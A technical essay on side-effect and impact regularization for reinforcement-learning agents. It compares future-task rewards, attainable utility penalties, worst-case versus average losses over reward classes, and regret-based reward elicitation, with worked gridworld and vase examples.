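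Krakovna and colleagues tested an exact version, which stores the distances between states, and an approximate version. The approximate version used a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the value of that goal from that state. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 training episodes.

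| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future task, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
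| Future task, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent gets a reward for being able to return to the starting state, which amounts to a future-task distribution with a single goal. It failed in Box because, whichever way it pushes the box, it ends up on the far side and can't return to the start. Its auxiliary reward is then zero for every route, so it takes the shortest one. The future-task agent pushed the box to the side, where it could still reach many of the other goals.

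The approximate version was much less reliable, but it still caused about a third as many side effects as an ordinary agent in the largest level, which the exact version couldn't handle. The difference in reliability may come partly from how the researchers set β, since they required the exact agents to earn the full task reward and the approximate agents only 90% of it. The network also learned from a changing pool of 100 states that the agent had encountered, which isn't a uniform sample of all states.

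In all of these levels, the side effect cuts off a large share of the states, so ten goals are enough to detect it. It also helps that the agent in the published algorithm draws new goals at every step, whereas an AUP agent keeps the same auxiliary rewards throughout. If ten goals miss some damage, the next ten will probably detect it, so the agent has no fixed set of blind spots to exploit.

### One broken vase under two distributions

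*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* puts both methods into one formula. Suppose that the designers reveal the true reward R with probability p at each step. Until they do, the agent behaves best if it treats each state s as worth

(1 − p) · (average of R(s)) + p · (average of V(R, s)),

where the averages run over a distribution of rewards that the designers might have in mind. The future-task method is approximately the case where this distribution is uniform over state indicators. The AUP gridworlds used independent uniform rewards instead.

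An example shows how much the choice matters. Ten yes-or-no features describe a room, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. The agent can switch nine of the features freely. The tenth is whether a vase is intact, and nobody can repair the vase once it breaks. The discount factor is close enough to 1 that travel time doesn't matter.

Breaking the vase makes 512 of the 1,024 goals unreachable, and each of those loses its full value of 1, so the average loss over all the goals is 0.5. If ten goals are sampled, the probability that none of them is unreachable is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

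Ten uniform random rewards would miss the broken vase equally rarely, but the losses would be tiny, because the best remaining state is almost as good as the best state before the vase broke. By the earlier formula for the expected maximum, the average loss is 1,024/1,025 − 512/513, or about 0.001. The broken vase therefore counts about 500 times as much under goals as under uniform rewards.

Designers could multiply λ by 500 to make up for this, but the two distributions also disagree about how damage adds up. Suppose that all ten features are vases that the agent can break but not repair:

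| Vases broken | States still reachable | Average loss over goals | Average loss over uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Under uniform rewards, breaking the early vases barely lowers the agent's value, and most of the loss comes only when few states are still reachable. If λ is large enough to protect the first vase, the penalty for breaking all ten is about 500 times the penalty for breaking the first. Under goals, by contrast, the first vase accounts for half of everything the agent can lose, and each further vase accounts for half as much as the one before. If the task forces the agent to break nine vases, it has hardly any reason to spare the tenth.

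A NeurIPS reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper suspected that the method would need a separate future task for every object. To keep a robot from knocking over statues in a museum, the reviewer argued, designers would need a task for each statue, while a penalty on irreversible change would cover them all. The calculation above suggests that this is too pessimistic, because each goal is a complete state that specifies the condition of every statue. If each statue is either standing or broken, half of the goals require any given statue to be standing, however many statues there are.

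The reviewer's worry is justified if the state description is more detailed. Suppose the pieces of a broken vase can lie in 99 arrangements, and the agent can change one arrangement into another. Only 1% of the goals now require an intact vase, so ten sampled goals miss the damage about 90% of the time. A uniform distribution over states therefore isn't neutral, because the share of goals that require an intact vase depends on how finely the designers describe the broken one. Krakovna told AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people, such as the colour of a vase but not the positions of its molecules.

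### What an average over goals certifies

Let A be the exact average loss over goals, with gains counted as zero. No goal's contribution can be larger than the whole average, so

loss for goal i ≤ A / F(i).

With 1,024 equally likely goals, an average loss of 0.0005 allows one goal to lose 0.51. To guarantee that no goal loses more than 0.1, designers need an average of at most about 0.0001. Ten sampled goals can't measure an average that precisely. If all ten lose nothing, the earlier formula for clean samples shows only that at most 26% of goals are affected, with 95% confidence. The average still gives a better bound here than under independent uniform rewards, where any particular reward has probability zero and the average places no limit on its loss.

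Applied to the goal of returning to the baseline state, the bound covers much more than goals. By the return-time bound, no reward between 0 and 1 can lose more than that goal does. Writing F(s₀) for the probability of this goal,

L(R) ≤ A / F(s₀) for every R between 0 and 1.

The future-task average implies a class-wide bound, but under a uniform distribution the bound is 1,024 times the average. Krakovna and colleagues point out that their method penalises every side effect that a reversibility reward penalises, because the starting state is one of the goals. But an action that removes only the agent's ability to return to that state adds just 1/1,024 to the average. Ten uniform draws include that goal about 1% of the time, and in a world as large as SafeLife they would almost never include it.

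Designers can fix this by choosing F themselves. If they give the baseline state a probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over the other states, no reward between 0 and 1 loses more than 2A. They should keep the other states because of cases like the Box level, where the agent can't return to the baseline state once it has pushed the box. The half of the distribution on that state then loses its full value whatever the agent does, and the certificate is useless, but the other half still distinguishes a box in the corner from one that can be moved. In an environment that changes by itself, the goal with probability one half must be the current baseline state, not the state at the start of the episode.

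### Whether simple goals cover complex tasks

Future tasks may be more complicated than reaching one state, and the NeurIPS reviewers questioned whether rewards of 0 and 1 were enough. Krakovna and colleagues expect these rewards to be enough because more complex tasks "can often be decomposed into such simple tasks". For example, if the agent avoids breaking two vases, it can also perform a task that involves both.

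This can fail when the agent has to do one thing after another. Suppose a drone waits at a depot with two units of fuel, and a flight between any two of the depot, customer A and customer B uses one unit. The drone can deliver to A and then to B. If an action wastes one unit, the drone can still reach either customer as quickly as before, but it can no longer serve both. If the goals are "be at A", "be at B" and "be at the depot", the waste makes none of them harder to achieve.

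The method detects this damage because its goals are complete states, which here include the fuel level. There are nine goals (three places times three fuel levels), and wasting a unit of fuel makes three of them unreachable, namely being at the depot with two units and being at either customer with one unit left. With γ close to 1, the average loss is 1/3.

A stronger claim holds. If no complete state loses more than ε as a goal, then the goal of returning to the baseline state loses at most ε. An agent that gets back to that state can do whatever it could have done from there, so every reward between 0 and 1 also loses at most ε, as does a task such as "A, then B". Complex tasks are therefore safe if every simple goal is safe, but the proof needs only one simple goal, returning to the baseline state. The claim also concerns the largest loss over goals, whereas the method controls the average.

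Complete states are impractical as goals outside small simulations, since nobody will ask a robot to restore the position of every air molecule. Krakovna told AXRP that she would define goals over high-level features that an agent learns while doing household tasks, and that a goal could also be a set of states. "Be at A" is such a set, and it includes every fuel level, so it doesn't account for the wasted fuel. Designers who use coarser goals to make the method practical have to check again whether important combinations of goals remain possible.

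### Learned and hand-written task distributions

Krakovna and colleagues propose learning F from human feedback, so that it reflects which future tasks people care about. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna also suggested that designers could give more weight to tasks that are more likely or more important, though she thought this might be unnecessary if the features already captured what matters to people. Under the bound A / F(i), a learned distribution would strengthen the guarantee for the tasks it weights more heavily and weaken it for the rest. If people mention twenty tasks and F gives each a probability of 5%, the loss on any of them is at most twenty times the average, but there is no guarantee for tasks that nobody mentioned.

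Research on household robots has since used distributions of this kind, mainly to save time and effort. In *Anticipatory Planning*, Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023) describe a robot clearing a dining table. The quickest plan is to put the plate on the desk, but that occupies the desk and leaves the plate further from the sink. Their robot instead minimises the cost of the current task plus the expected cost of one next task. They tested this method in a simulated world of blocks and coloured regions, with 20 to 25 hand-written tasks per environment. They trained a neural network on about 50,000 examples to estimate the expected future cost, and the method lowered total cost by 5%.

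If the robot could also rearrange the environment before it received any task, the saving was 11%. The baseline filter is meant to prevent this kind of preparation, since Krakovna and colleagues want an agent without a task to follow the baseline policy. Rearranging the room makes sense if designers know which tasks will come and who else uses the room, but a robot that only guesses at future tasks might take the sushi off the belt.

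*Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) extends the approach to the detailed movements and positions in tasks such as loading a cabinet. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applies the formula for one next task to larger homes. In both, the robot minimises an expected cost, so the cost of a single task can still rise sharply.

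The future-task method and AUP also leave out what other people and machines can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both methods protect the agent's own options. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) addresses this for robots that share a home or a restaurant. Each robot has its own distribution of tasks, and the acting robot adds up every robot's expected future costs. In one example, only the cleaning robot can wash dishes. Leaving a dirty bowl on the counter barely affects its own next task, but the cook then has to ask for help before using the bowl.

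In simulations with two robots in a home, this approach reduced cost by 10.4% compared with planning each task in isolation and by 4.5% compared with considering only the acting robot's future tasks. With three robots in a restaurant, where their abilities differed more, the reductions were 20.5% and 6.7%. The method still minimises a sum, so small gains for the other robots can outweigh a large loss for one.

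*Be Considerate* (2021) comes closer to a guarantee for every goal. It also rewards an agent for the future returns of others, but one variant uses the lowest return among all value functions with non-zero probability instead of the average. Designers then have to decide only which goals are possible, not how likely each one is. However, the lowest return differs from the largest loss. If one person's goal was unachievable from the start, its value is zero whatever the agent does, so the minimum stays at zero however much the agent harms everyone else. Another variant caps each value at its level in the starting state, so improvements earn nothing, but it then averages the results. To bound the loss for every listed goal, designers would have to combine the two ideas by measuring each goal's drop from the baseline and penalising the largest drop.

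## Choosing the reward class: strength of the guarantee against freedom to act

A limit on the largest loss protects only the rewards in the class, so designers have a reason to include as many as possible. But adding rewards can raise the largest loss over the class and cannot lower it, so fewer actions stay within the limit as the class grows.

### What a wide class forbids

If the class contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the earlier agent with 100 permanent outcomes has a worst-case loss of 1 whether it destroys one outcome or 99. Under uniform random rewards, the average loss is about 0.0001 for destroying one outcome and 0.49 for destroying 99.

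Any limit below 1 on the worst loss therefore forbids both actions and any other action that permanently removes an outcome, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

Designers could replace the limit with a penalty of λ times the worst loss, which the task reward can outweigh. The penalty is then the same whether a single action destroys one outcome or 99. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers using AUP can lower λ until the agent acts effectively. With a worst-loss penalty, this is dangerous because any λ low enough to let the agent destroy one outcome also lets it destroy 99.

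With narrower classes, we can tell such actions apart. Suppose the outcomes lie along a single feature at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and rewards in the two narrower classes have slopes of at most 1.

| What the agent destroys | Worst loss, all rewards in [0, 1] | Worst loss, Lipschitz | Worst loss, linear | Average, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome at 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
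| Everything except the two ends | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Everything except the outcome at 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

With a limit of 0.1, choosing the Lipschitz class allows only the first action, which seems about right. Choosing the linear class also lets the agent destroy 98 outcomes, because every linear reward has its best outcome at one of the ends.

Designers can adjust the Lipschitz class by letting rewards change K times as fast. To stay under the limit, the agent must then leave a surviving outcome within 0.1/K of every outcome it destroys. For K = 1, five well-placed survivors are enough, so the agent can destroy up to 95 outcomes. For K = 5 it can destroy up to 80, and for K = 10 up to 66. Above K = 10 it cannot destroy any, because neighbouring outcomes are 0.01 apart.

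### When the class leaves out the true reward

The guarantee weakens only slightly if the true reward is close to the class but not in it. Suppose some reward in the class differs from the true reward by at most η in every state. If the loss is at most ε for every reward in the class, the 2η bound used for covers shows that the loss for the true reward is at most ε + 2η.

If the reward class is badly wrong, the allowance for error can leave the guarantee empty. Suppose a grower's reward is 1 when the greenhouse is at 20 degrees and falls steadily to 0 at 0 and 40 degrees. Every linear function of temperature is off by at least 0.5 somewhere in this range, so the allowance, 2η, is 1 and the guarantee is empty. If designers add the square of the temperature as a second feature, the best fit is off by at most 0.125, and the allowance falls to 0.25. If they add the distance from 20 degrees instead,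 the fit is exact. But each added feature also widens the class, which may rule out actions that the grower wouldn't mind.

η must bound the error in every state, and the usual ways of fitting a reward don't keep that bound small. Such fitting is used in zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent trains without any reward so that it can pursue a new one immediately. When features can't express a reward exactly, *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends the best linear approximation. This is commonly found by least squares, which minimises the average squared error over the training data. If the fit is off by 1 in a state that makes up 1% of the data and exact elsewhere, the average squared error is only 0.01, but η is 1. An action that makes this state unreachable could then remove all the true reward available to the agent without reducing the fitted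 reward available.

Learned features don't remove the problem. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compares successor features with a method that seems to cover any reward and concludes that, with d features, both methods give exactly optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

### Specifying the class, or asking about it

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with what is known so far. The knowledge can come from bounds that an expert supplies, from answers to questions, or from watching what people do. The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the value it gives up compared with the best policy,

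regret(π, R) = v(R, s₀) − v(π, R, s₀),

and Regan and Boutilier look for the policy whose largest regret over the feasible set is smallest. If that largest regret is δ, no other policy beats it by more than δ under any feasible reward.

Keeping the largest regret small is a stricter demand than keeping the loss small, because regret applies to one policy that has to serve every feasible reward, while the loss assumes that the agent will learn the reward and then do its best for it. With three permanent outcomes and all rewards between 0 and 1, an agent does best by choosing among the outcomes with equal probability. Its largest regret is still 2/3, even though it has destroyed nothing, and with 100 outcomes it rises to 0.99. Minimax regret therefore suits an agent that nobody can correct later, and the loss suits one that people can redirect.

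To compute the policy, Regan and Boutilier find the best policy against a short list of rewards, search the feasible set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret, add that reward to the list, and repeat. The search is slow because it needs a binary variable for each state-action pair. They also use a faster approximation, but it gives only a lower bound on the regret, so it can show that a policy is bad but not that it is good. Other methods first list every policy that is best for some feasible reward. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that this list can be very long, and widening the feasible set cannot shorten it.

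Turner and colleagues objected that designers may be unable to specify a reasonable feasible set. Regan and Boutilier in effect answer this by starting with a wide set and narrowing it only where it matters. Their agent uses the regret calculation to choose which questions to ask, each of the form "Is the reward here at least b?" People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the question can be posed as a choice. With b = 0.1, a supervisor would choose between getting the outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of the worst.

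A few answers from the supervisor can restore much of the agent's freedom. Suppose the agent needs to destroy outcome c, and the class contains all rewards between 0 and 1. The loss can't exceed R(c), so if the supervisor says that c is worth less than 0.1, the worst loss over the remaining rewards is below 0.1. If the supervisor says that some other outcome is worth at least 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1 whatever c is worth, even if the agent destroys all 99 outcomes other than that one.

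In 2018, Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed asking a supervisor which features of the world the agent may change, a scheme that Turner and colleagues describe as a whitelist. With ten yes-or-no features, ten questions can replace questions about 1,024 separate states. But a supervisor may say that a delivery drone's fuel level can change, because nobody values fuel for its own sake, and the drone may then be unable to serve its second customer. Regan and Boutilier warn that people may similarly confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, calling a state good only because it leads to other good states. Designers should therefore use the answers to narrow the class of rewards but still compute the loss, since permission to change a feature doesn't prove that the change is harmless.

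Turner and colleagues would rather not specify a class. They speculate that in environments the agent can only partly observe, a small sample of "somewhat task-relevant" auxiliary rewards would be enough. For example, an agent could first learn to handle vases, to clean and to make widgets. Its designers could then give it a more ambitious task and use the three learned Q functions in the AUP penalty. This takes little extra work, and an agent that knows how to handle vases will register many kinds of harm to them that nobody thought to list. But Turner and colleagues didn't test the idea. The objection to feasible sets also partly applies, since someone has to decide which rewards are relevant. And by the earlier certificate for mixtures, an action that doesn't reduce the attainable value of any of the three rewards can still reduce that of a mixture by up to 2/3.

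### Other people's value functions

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, bases its reward class on the people and machines that will use the environment next. The acting agent has a list of value functions these others might have, with a probability for each. When it finishes its task, its extra reward is the final state's average value across these functions, its lowest value, or an average with each value capped at its starting level.

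The researchers measured the effect of the average in four kitchen tasks. The table shows how many extra steps the next user needed because of the first agent's actions.

| First agent's extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| For its own future tasks | 0 | impossible | 1 | −2 |
| For the next user's value | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

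In Peanut, the next user has an allergy, so the kitchen needs two steps of disinfecting instead of one step of cleaning. If an agent imagines doing the next task itself, it just cleans. In Salt, a tall agent that thinks only of itself may leave the salt on a shelf that the next user is too short to reach easily. In Cookies, the considerate agent preheats the oven, which saves the next user two steps. To help the next user, the considerate agent took two extra steps in Peanut and one each in Salt and Cookies.

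This is good evidence for using the right person's abilities, but not for averaging. In these tasks the acting agent was certain which value function came next, so there was only one on the list, and the average and the minimum were the same.

The researchers compared all three rules in a small example. Six agents enter a room from different places, each wanting to play with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. Under the average, the first agent leaves the doll close to the majority. Under the lowest value, it places the doll to minimise the distance to whichever agent is furthest away. Under the capped average, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6. The plain average allows that harm because the benefits to the others outweigh it.

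Another example shows how an average leaves some agents out when protecting them takes a lot of effort. An agent can put a key in any of three places, and five other agents may later need it. When the weight on the others' abilities is 1, the agent chooses the nearest place, which only two of the five can reach. At a weight of 5 it chooses a place that four can reach, and it makes the long walk to the place that all five can reach only at a weight of 25. A designer who insisted on protecting all five wouldn't need to find the right weight, but would have to accept the long walk however little the fifth agent needed the key.

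Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong distribution can lead the agent to cause harm, and the 2021 version of *Be Considerate* says they haven't addressed how to acquire a realistic one. They also point out that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. This affects a maximum as well as an average, because an agent whose rewards are ten times as large as the others' will usually determine the largest loss.

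### Between the average and the maximum

A natural compromise between the average and the maximum is the tail average, which is the average loss over the worst-affected share q of rewards. Financial risk managers call the same quantity expected shortfall. At q = 100% it is the ordinary average, and as q shrinks it approaches the largest loss that the distribution can produce. For the two actions with 100 outcomes and uniform random rewards, it takes these values:

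| Rewards averaged | Destroying 1 outcome | Destroying 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| Worst 5% | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| Worst 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Single worst reward | 1 | 1 |

A limit of 0.1 on the worst 5% permits the first action and forbids the second. This limit is also better than a percentile, which restricts how many rewards lose more than ε but allows those rewards to lose everything. Regan and Boutilier make a related criticism of an earlier percentile method by Delage and Mannor. They describe it as less pessimistic than a worst-case approach but without a bound on performance.

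However, the tail average depends on the distribution of rewards almost as much as the ordinary average does. With uniform rewards, the agent could destroy about 65 of the 100 outcomes before the worst-affected 5% of reward functions lost more than 0.1 on average, because the best remaining outcome is usually nearly as good as the best original one. If each reward function is 1 in one random outcome and 0 elsewhere, destroying a single outcome gives a tail average of 0.2.

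Tail averages are also harder to estimate. A sample of thirty rewards contains only one or two from the worst 5%, and designers need a sample of about 600 to get thirty from the tail. They can avoid this by tightly bounding the average loss over all rewards, with gains counted as zero. If that average is A, the average loss over the worst fraction q is at most A/q, so an overall average of 0.005 guarantees an average of at most 0.1 for the worst 5%.

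Designers can also limit the maximum loss for some rewards and the average loss for others. Suppose the 100 outcomes fall into four groups of 25, such as four kinds of product that a factory can make. Designers could require zero loss for every reward that values all outcomes within a group equally, and an average loss of at most 0.01 under uniform rewards. The first condition alone would let the agent destroy 96 outcomes, as long as it left one in each group. The second requires at least 50 outcomes to survive. Together they let the agent destroy up to 50 outcomes without eliminating any group.

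Small errors in the groups weaken this combination's guarantee only slightly. If the true reward varies by at most 0.1 within each group, it lies within 0.05 of a reward that is constant within each group, so it loses at most 0.1. But someone who needs one particular outcome is still protected only by the guarantee for the average.

The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* gives another combination, a formula that averages over the value functions each person might have and then takes the lowest result across people. This makes sense if designers can estimate what each person is likely to want but don't want to trade one person's interests against another's. The paper reports no experiment with this formula, which would have to use losses instead of values to measure harm.

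### What zero-shot learning suggests about the distribution

Averaging over rewards requires a distribution over them. Researchers in zero-shot learning need one too, because they judge an agent by its average performance on tasks it didn't know about in training. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, considers three distributions that assume very little. In the first, every state has an independent, normally distributed reward (white noise). In the second, the agent has to reach one random goal. In the third, rewards of random size and sign are scattered over random states. The same features are best for all three.

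This result doesn't carry over to impact penalties, so their designers still need to consider which distribution they use. Ollivier assumes a strong penalty for departing from a reference policy and ignores effects that become negligible when that penalty is large. The remaining effects depend only on averages of products of rewards, which are the same for white noise and random goals. Attainable utility depends on the best available option, so the whole distribution matters. That is why one broken vase could count about 500 times as much under random goals as under uniform rewards.

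The choice of reward class also matters in zero-shot learning without the strong penalty. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), the best single feature for white-noise rewards is zero in all but two states, provided that the agent can reach any state and stay there and that γ is close to 1. The agent compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the state with the higher one. The same happens with normally distributed rewards that vary smoothly between neighbouring states. Random goals instead require features that distinguish every state from every other.

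A feature like this is optimal for average performance but would be a very poor basis for an impact guarantee. With 100 outcomes, every nonzero reward that is linear in the feature is highest at one of the same two outcomes. The agent could therefore make the other 98 unreachable without any loss for any reward in the class.

Ollivier suggests penalising variance across rewards so that the agent doesn't do very badly on some tasks. For limiting impact, this has the same weakness as an average, because a loss that occurs under few reward functions adds little variance. If the agent destroys one of 100 outcomes, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the loss is about 0.0014, although the worst loss is 1.

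Drawing goals from the states in the training data, as Ollivier does, could make the future-task method less sensitive to how finely designers describe a broken vase. If the vase is intact in 99% of the data, 99% of goals require an intact vase, however many arrangements of fragments the designers distinguish. To keep this advantage, designers should give every goal the same reward. Ollivier gives rarer goals proportionally larger rewards, for mathematical reasons, which would cancel the effect in an average over goals. The data must also come from normal operation, not from an exploring agent that has already broken the vase.

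Ollivier mainly recommends mixing several distributions, though he says it is unclear how far this prevents overly narrow features. For an impact penalty, if a distribution makes up a share m of the mixture, the average loss under that distribution is at most the mixture's average loss divided by m, again with gains counted as zero. Designers who can't decide between uniform rewards and random goals can give each a share of one half. The average loss under either one is then at most twice the average they measure for the mixture.
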